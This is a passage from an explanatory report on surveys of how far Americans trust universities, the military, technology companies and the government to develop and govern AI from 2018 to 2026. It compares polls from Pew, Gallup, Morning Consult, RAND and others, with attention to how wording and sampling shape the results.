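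The survey also indicates how results could be skewed if online panels contain too many technology enthusiasts. People who had used six or more of ten kinds of technology, from smartphones to virtual reality, were more trusting than lighter users. Counting "somewhat trust" answers, the difference was 17 points for both university scientists and Facebook, but only 8 for the White House. A panel with too many heavy users would therefore overstate trust in scientists and Facebook about equally, and rank government too low.

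### The Queensland and KPMG series

Nicole Gillespie, a professor of management who studies trust, has led a series of international surveys with the accounting firm KPMG. An early one covered more than 6,000 people in the US and four other countries, according to the University of Queensland's *Australians lack trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

*Trust in artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2023) covers the 2022 wave, which surveyed 17,193 people in 17 countries, about 1,000 in each. Respondents came from commercial online panels matched to each country's population on age, gender and region. The survey ran in September and October, just before the release of ChatGPT. Across the 17 countries, 76% to 82% had confidence in universities, research institutions and defence organisations to develop, use and govern AI in the public's best interests, according to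 the University of Queensland's *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*.

Americans gave similar answers. Between 71% and 77% had moderate to high confidence in national universities, international research organisations and defence forces. But 49% had little or no confidence in the government, and 39% had little or none in commercial organisations. Universities and the military were near the top again, four years later and with a different polling method.

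The percentages are much higher than in 2018 partly because they include "moderate" confidence, whereas the Wisconsin figures leave out the middle answer. The question also combined developing AI with governing it, so the 2022 result doesn't separately measure trust in the military to manage AI, which nobody rated in 2018. Before the questions on trust and governance, respondents read about one of five subjects, such as AI in healthcare, in hiring or in general, so some may have rated the defence forces with medical diagnosis in mind.

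The next wave ran from November 2024 to January 2025 and covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). Gillespie had by then moved to Melbourne. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, asked about confidence in five kinds of institution "to develop and use AI in the best interests of the public". Defence forces were no longer among them. In the advanced economies, a group that includes the US, the results were:

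| Institution | Moderate or high confidence | High confidence only |
|---|---:|---:|
| Universities and research institutions | 85% | 50% |
| Healthcare institutions | 78% | 41% |
| Big technology companies | 64% | 30% |
| Commercial organisations | 60% | 23% |
| Government | 58% | 26% |

The discussion of these results gives only ranges for the US. It places the US in one group of countries where 50% to 67% of people lack confidence in their government, and in another where 46% to 60% have at least moderate confidence in big technology companies. These ranges are consistent with the 2018 finding that Americans trusted technology companies more than the federal government, but they don't confirm it because they overlap.

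The 2025 question is close to the 2018 question about developing AI, with "develop and use" in place of "develop". Gillespie and colleagues may well have adapted the 2018 question, although they don't credit Zhang and Dafoe in their discussion of these results or in the 2022 country summaries.

They found that people with more confidence in these institutions were more willing to trust AI systems (a correlation of 0.54) and to accept their use (0.52). Zhang and Dafoe had looked for such a relationship without finding one. A correlation of 0.54 means that confidence in institutions and trust in AI share about 29% of their variation ($0.54^2$). In a statistical model comparing several influences on trust in AI, confidence in institutions and belief in current safeguards together mattered most, ahead of expected benefits, knowledge and perceived risks.

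These correlations are stronger evidence for a link than the 2018 null result is against one, because there are doubts about what went into the 2018 regressions. But they pool 47 countries, and some, such as India and China, score high on both measures, which could produce much of the correlation even if the link is weak among Americans. People who choose high numbers on every question would also inflate the correlations. The correlations also don't show that trust in institutions makes people trust AI, since people who like AI may think better of whoever builds it.

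### The 2023 follow-up and its recontact panel

In early 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI, where the 2018 survey began, surveyed Americans again. YouGov interviewed 4,000 adults between 17 January and 8 February, including 775 who had taken part in 2018. The polling company Deltapoll interviewed 9,350 more people in ten European countries in January and February.

Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues released one finding that April in *Preliminary Survey Results*. The share of Americans who agreed that AI "requires careful management" had risen from 83% in 2018 to 91%, and the share who "totally" agreed had risen from 52% to 71%. In Europe, 92% agreed.

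Both American increases are well outside the margin of error, and the wording had stayed the same. The share answering "I don't know" fell by six points, so most of the eight-point rise in agreement could have come from undecided people making up their minds. Strength of feeling changed more, with the share who only "tend to agree" falling from 31% to 20%. Dreksler and colleagues note that a statement like this invites agreement. Few people would probably want careless management, and the question leaves open who should do the managing, so someone who trusts Google and someone who wants Congress to restrain it can both totally agree.

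In a *recontact panel*, the same people answer again, so researchers can see how individuals' answers changed. If trust in Microsoft stays at 44%, two separate samples can't show whether nobody changed their mind or equal numbers gained and lost trust. Dreksler and colleagues said their final report would cover every question and describe how the 775 respondents' answers had changed. The April 2023 release has no results for the panel and none on trust in actors, so it can't show whether Americans' confidence in any institution had changed since 2018.

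Even full results might reveal little about how trust in individual actors changed. In 2018, each person rated five of 15 actors on developing AI, so only about 258 of the 775 rated any given actor. If each person in 2023 again rated five of the same 15, chosen at random, about 86 people would have rated any given actor both times, too few to detect anything but a large shift.

*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, lists the lack of high-quality tracking studies among the critical gaps in research on public opinion about AI.

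## Polls from 2023 to 2026 on trusting companies and government with AI

In February 2026, a third of American adults had at least some confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and a quarter had at least some confidence in the US government to regulate it effectively. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, most pollsters have asked only about companies and government, leaving out the military and universities, which scored highest in 2018.

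### Pew's questions about companies and the government

Those figures come from Pew Research Center (2026), which surveyed 5,119 adults from 17 to 23 February. Its panel, unlike YouGov's, is a probability sample recruited from home addresses. Pew asked about confidence in the government "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence (AI) effectively" and in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly". It had also asked both questions in August 2024.

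| Confidence (%) | Government, 2024 | Government, 2026 | Companies, 2024 | Companies, 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A great deal | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Quite a bit | 5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Some | 22 | 20 | 24 | 25 |
| Not too much | 41 | 41 | 39 | 38 |
| None | 21 | 26 | 20 | 21 |
| Not sure | 9 | 7 | 8 | 6 |

Overall confidence in companies changed little because the two parties moved in opposite directions. According to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), the share with little or no confidence in companies fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats. The share with little or no confidence in the government changed more, falling from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rising from 54% to 74% among Democrats.

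The most likely cause is the change of president in January 2025. Trust in the government has followed the same pattern on subjects unrelated to AI. AP-NORC (2026) found that the share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies rose from 26% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, while the Democratic share fell from 72% to 41%.

Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) reports much higher trust in the government on a different question. In a survey of 3,605 adults from 24 to 30 March 2025, 44% trusted the US "a lot or some" to regulate AI effectively. That is 15 points more than the share with at least some confidence in August 2024, and 19 points more than in February 2026. The answer options probably explain much of the difference, since "some" is the middle of five answers on the confidence question but came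 just below "a lot" on the trust question. By March 2025, Republicans were already the more trusting party, at 54% against 36% of Democrats, according to The Next Web (2026).

AI experts' confidence in companies varies with where the experts work. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,013 US-based experts who had written for or presented at AI conferences. Of those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. The company experts may know more about how firms handle safety, but many were rating their own employers.

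### Businesses and AI executives

Gallup and Bentley University ask every year, "How much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" (Bentley University, *Business in Society Report 2026*, 2026). In 2025, 31% answered "a lot" or "some", up 10 points since 2023, according to Bentley-Gallup (2025). The 2023 survey covered 5,458 adults (SHRM, *What Workers Want, Where Employers Fall Short*).

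Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share then slipped to 27% in 2026. Views changed most among adults under 30, whose trust fell from 30% to 20%, while the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Republicans remained the most trusting party, but their trust fell from 41% to 35%. The question covers any business that uses AI, including a supermarket that schedules shifts with it, so it doesn't directly measure trust in the companies that build AI.

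Americans also report little trust in AI developers and their executives. In 2023 the Sentience Institute, a non-profit research group, found that 23% of Americans trusted AI companies to put safety over profits. In September 2026, 24% had "a lot" or "some" trust in the leaders of AI companies and 74% had little or none, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These similar results don't show that trust stayed the same, because the polls asked different questions. A person can trust an executive in general and still expect the company to choose profit when it conflicts with safety.

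The most quoted figure from 2023 comes from the AI Policy Institute, which reported in July that 82% of voters said tech executives can't be trusted to regulate themselves. The institute is an advocacy group that wants stronger regulation, and it asked voters to agree or disagree with a statement, which tends to inflate agreement. Quinnipiac's poll is a better guide because it offered a range of answers from "a lot" of trust to "none at all", and it still found that three-quarters of Americans had little trust in AI executives.

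### Whether Meta still comes last

No 2026 poll in this group repeats the 2018 questions about named companies. The nearest evidence is from the polling company Morning Consult, which asks whether people trust a brand "to do the right thing". Laughlin (2026), in *The AI Trust Report*, gives these results for March and April 2026, with the last two columns calculated from them:

| AI brand | Trust (%) | Distrust (%) | No opinion (%) | Trust minus distrust | Trust among people with an opinion (%) |
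|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini (Google) | 38 | 15 | 47 | 23 | 72 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 37 | 16 | 47 | 21 | 70 |
| OpenAI | 32 | 23 | 44 | 9 | 58 |
| Perplexity AI | 20 | 12 | 68 | 8 | 63 |
| Meta AI | 38 | 30 | 32 | 8 | 56 |
| Anthropic | 17 | 9 | 73 | 8 | 65 |
| Character.AI | 21 | 15 | 64 | 6 | 58 |
| DeepSeek AI | 16 | 16 | 68 | 0 | 50 |
| xAI | about 9 | 11 | 80 | about −2 | about 45 |

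Meta AI has the highest share of distrust, 30%, but it also ties with Gemini for the highest share of trust, because more people have an opinion about it. On balance, it ranks well behind the Google and Microsoft products, as Facebook ranked behind those companies in 2018. It is no longer last, because DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and xAI, founded by Elon Musk, both do worse. Neither existed in 2018.

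A brand is distinct from its parent company, so some people who use Meta AI may still distrust Meta. The question also doesn't mention AI or the public interest. When Morning Consult asked 1,048 adults on 6 May 2026 whether "AI companies" could be trusted to use AI responsibly, those who said no outnumbered those who said yes by 14 points. Most of the individual brands had more trust than distrust. In 2018, by contrast, "tech companies" scored at least as well as any named company.

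Anthropic ranked 15th of 100 companies for reputation in the Axios Harris Poll 100, and OpenAI ranked 68th (Axios, 2026). But people rated only companies they knew at least somewhat well (The Harris Poll, 2026). In Morning Consult's survey, 73% of Americans had no opinion of Anthropic, so its high rank reflects the views of a minority who know it.

These ratings now differ more by party. OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Meta's gap also widened, while Anthropic's was only 1 point.

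### Whether the military and universities would still lead

Americans probably still trust universities with AI more than they trust technology companies. In Morning Consult's May survey, people who did not trust "schools and universities" to use AI responsibly outnumbered those who did by 3 points. The gap was 14 points for AI companies, 18 for large tech companies and 28 for the federal government. Schools and universities came first among the organisations comparable to those in the 2018 survey. Each gap has a margin of error of up to about six points, so their lead over AI companies is probably real. But respondents may have been thinking of AI in classrooms, whereas the 2018 question was about researchers who develop it.

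Morning Consult didn't list the military, but general confidence in it remains high. In June, Gallup (2026) found that 61% of Americans had "a great deal" or "quite a lot" of confidence in the military, 38% in higher education and 20% in large technology companies. The poll covered 1,001 adults, according to Axios' *America's trust in institutions keeps tanking* (2026).

These figures probably exaggerate how far the military would lead on AI. In 2018 it was only five points ahead of tech companies when people were asked whom they trusted to develop AI, even though general confidence in it was also very high then. Gallup reports that Republicans are 46 points more likely than Democrats to be confident in the military, so a new survey might find it near the top among Republicans and far down the list among Democrats.

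The party pattern is reversed for higher education, which Democrats trust more than Republicans do. Half of Democrats now have high confidence in it, down 11 points from a year earlier, according to Higher Ed Dive. People who lack confidence most often blame political agendas, high costs and poor preparation for work. These are not reasons to distrust university researchers who work on AI, so the figure for higher education may understate trust in them.

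A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon offers a more direct test of opinion about AI and the armed forces. In late February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline to allow the military broader use of its Claude models or risk losing a $200 million contract. Anthropic refused to let the military use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

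Change Research surveyed 1,541 registered voters from 8 to 12 March for *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026). After reading a description of the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, 47% sided with Anthropic and 31% with Hegseth and the department. Democrats favoured Anthropic by 78% to 4%, and Republicans favoured Hegseth by 62% to 14%. In a survey of 1,976 adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, 53% said companies should have the right to keep their AI out of uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons (*Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits*, 2026).

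So much of the public does not want to leave military AI to the military's judgement. This is compatible with fairly high trust in the armed forces, because Hegseth is a political appointee and someone who trusts the generals may dislike him. Among voters from military families, 44% sided with Anthropic and 35% with Hegseth.

### When people must choose one body

RAND, a research organisation, surveyed 2,000 adults in March and April 2025 for *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026). It asked whom they would "trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. Respondents chose one answer rather than rating each. The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight, or none of the above.

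"None of the above" was the most common answer. More than half of those who chose another option picked one of the two partnerships. Private firms and the US government each had moderate support. Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, but some people who chose it may distrust every option on the list. Most respondents still thought supervision of AI was important, with 78% rating the importance of monitoring the most capable systems at 6 or higher out of 10.

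People who cared more about monitoring were also more likely to choose a multinational partnership. In a regression controlling for age, sex, income and views on competition with China, each extra point in the importance they gave monitoring raised the odds of choosing a partnership, rather than "none of the above", by about 23% ($e^{0.208} \approx 1.23$) and lowered the odds of choosing private firms by about 9%.

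A forced choice can put institutions in a different order from a confidence rating because the two count different things. A rating counts everyone whose trust passes a cut-off, as in the Wisconsin survey. A forced choice counts only the people whose trust in institution $a$, again written $T_a$, is higher than their trust in any other:

$$\text{choice}_a=\Pr(T_a>T_b\ \text{for every other}\ b)$$

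Suppose that 45 people out of 100 trust the government most, 40 trust companies most and 15 trust a partnership most. If everyone has a fair amount of confidence in the partnership, but nobody has any in the government or companies unless that is their first choice, the partnership gets 100% on a rating question but finishes last in a forced choice. In RAND's survey, partnerships did well even as first choices, so they are more than an acceptable compromise. But their combined total comes from two options, while the government and private firms had one each.

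Asking people to choose between companies and the government can also reverse which one ranks higher. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) of 1,690 adults, 49% said the government should generally have the final say in disputes with AI companies about safety, and 15% said the companies should. In Pew's survey four months earlier, companies scored 8 points higher than the government. People can doubt that the government will regulate AI well and still prefer it to companies judging their own products.

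Opinions about particular disputes are weaker. When asked whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe, 30% of respondents chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic, but 56% said they didn't know enough about the situation. In March, voters had preferred Anthropic's position to Hegseth's, but that question was about a company's right to refuse a use of its product, not its right to certify that the product is safe.

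### Has trust changed since 2018?

On the 2018 manage question, 42% of Americans had confidence in tech companies and 27% in the federal government. The nearest recent questions from a large, randomly recruited sample are Pew's, with 33% for companies and 25% for the government if "some" confidence counts. Much more than the year differs between the two surveys:

| | Zhang and Dafoe, June 2018 | Pew Research Center, February 2026 |
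|---|---|---|
| Companies | Tech companies | US companies |
| Verb for companies | Manage the development and use of AI | Develop and use AI |
| Verb for government | Manage the development and use of AI | Regulate the use of AI |
| Standard | In the best interests of the public | "Responsibly" for companies, "effectively" for government |
| Scale | Four levels | Five levels, with "some" in the middle |
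| "Don't know" or "not sure" | 13% for both | 6% for companies, 7% for government |
| Sample | Matched volunteers | Panel recruited at random |
| Mode | Online | Mostly online, some by telephone |

The shares of people expressing confidence are hard to compare, because "a fair amount" in 2018 could correspond to either "quite a bit" or "some" in 2026. The two lowest answers are easier to compare, since both scales end with "not too much" and then no confidence at all. In 2018, 45% gave one of those two answers for tech companies and 60% for the federal government. In 2026, 59% did for companies and 67% for the government.

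Pew's additional middle answer should, if anything, have drawn people away from "not too much", so the scale probably didn't cause the 14-point rise in distrust of companies. The other differences might have, since "U.S. companies" includes insurers and banks, and YouGov's volunteers may be unusually comfortable with technology. Pew's two questions about government regulation gave results at least 15 points apart, so a change of wording could produce a 14-point difference.

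Another poll gives a different result for the government. In December 2025, Morning Consult asked 1,800 people how much they trusted the Trump Administration "to regulate AI in a way that protects the public", with answer options similar to those used in 2018. According to Tech Oversight Project's *National Tracking Poll #2512120* (2026), commissioned by a group critical of large technology companies, 15% said "a great deal" and 21% "a fair amount". The combined 36% is 9 points above the federal government's score in 2018. But 39% answered "not at all", which is also higher than the 32% who had no confidence in 2018. Naming the president probably pushed supporters and opponents towards opposite ends of the scale.

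Trust in companies to handle AI has probably fallen since 2018, but these polls can't show by how much. There is no clear evidence that trust in the government to do so has changed. Companies still score higher than the government on confidence questions, but in Pew's surveys their lead was only 3 points in August 2024 and 8 in February 2026, so the lead seems to vary with politics.

More polls won't resolve this if each uses its own wording. Dreksler and colleagues had a database of about 1,800 questions from 218 studies between 2014 and 2023 for their 2025 review, but they still noted a shortage of good tracking studies and too little use of questions that had been tested to check what they measure. They also found that trust in both tech companies and governments to govern AI well was often low to middling.
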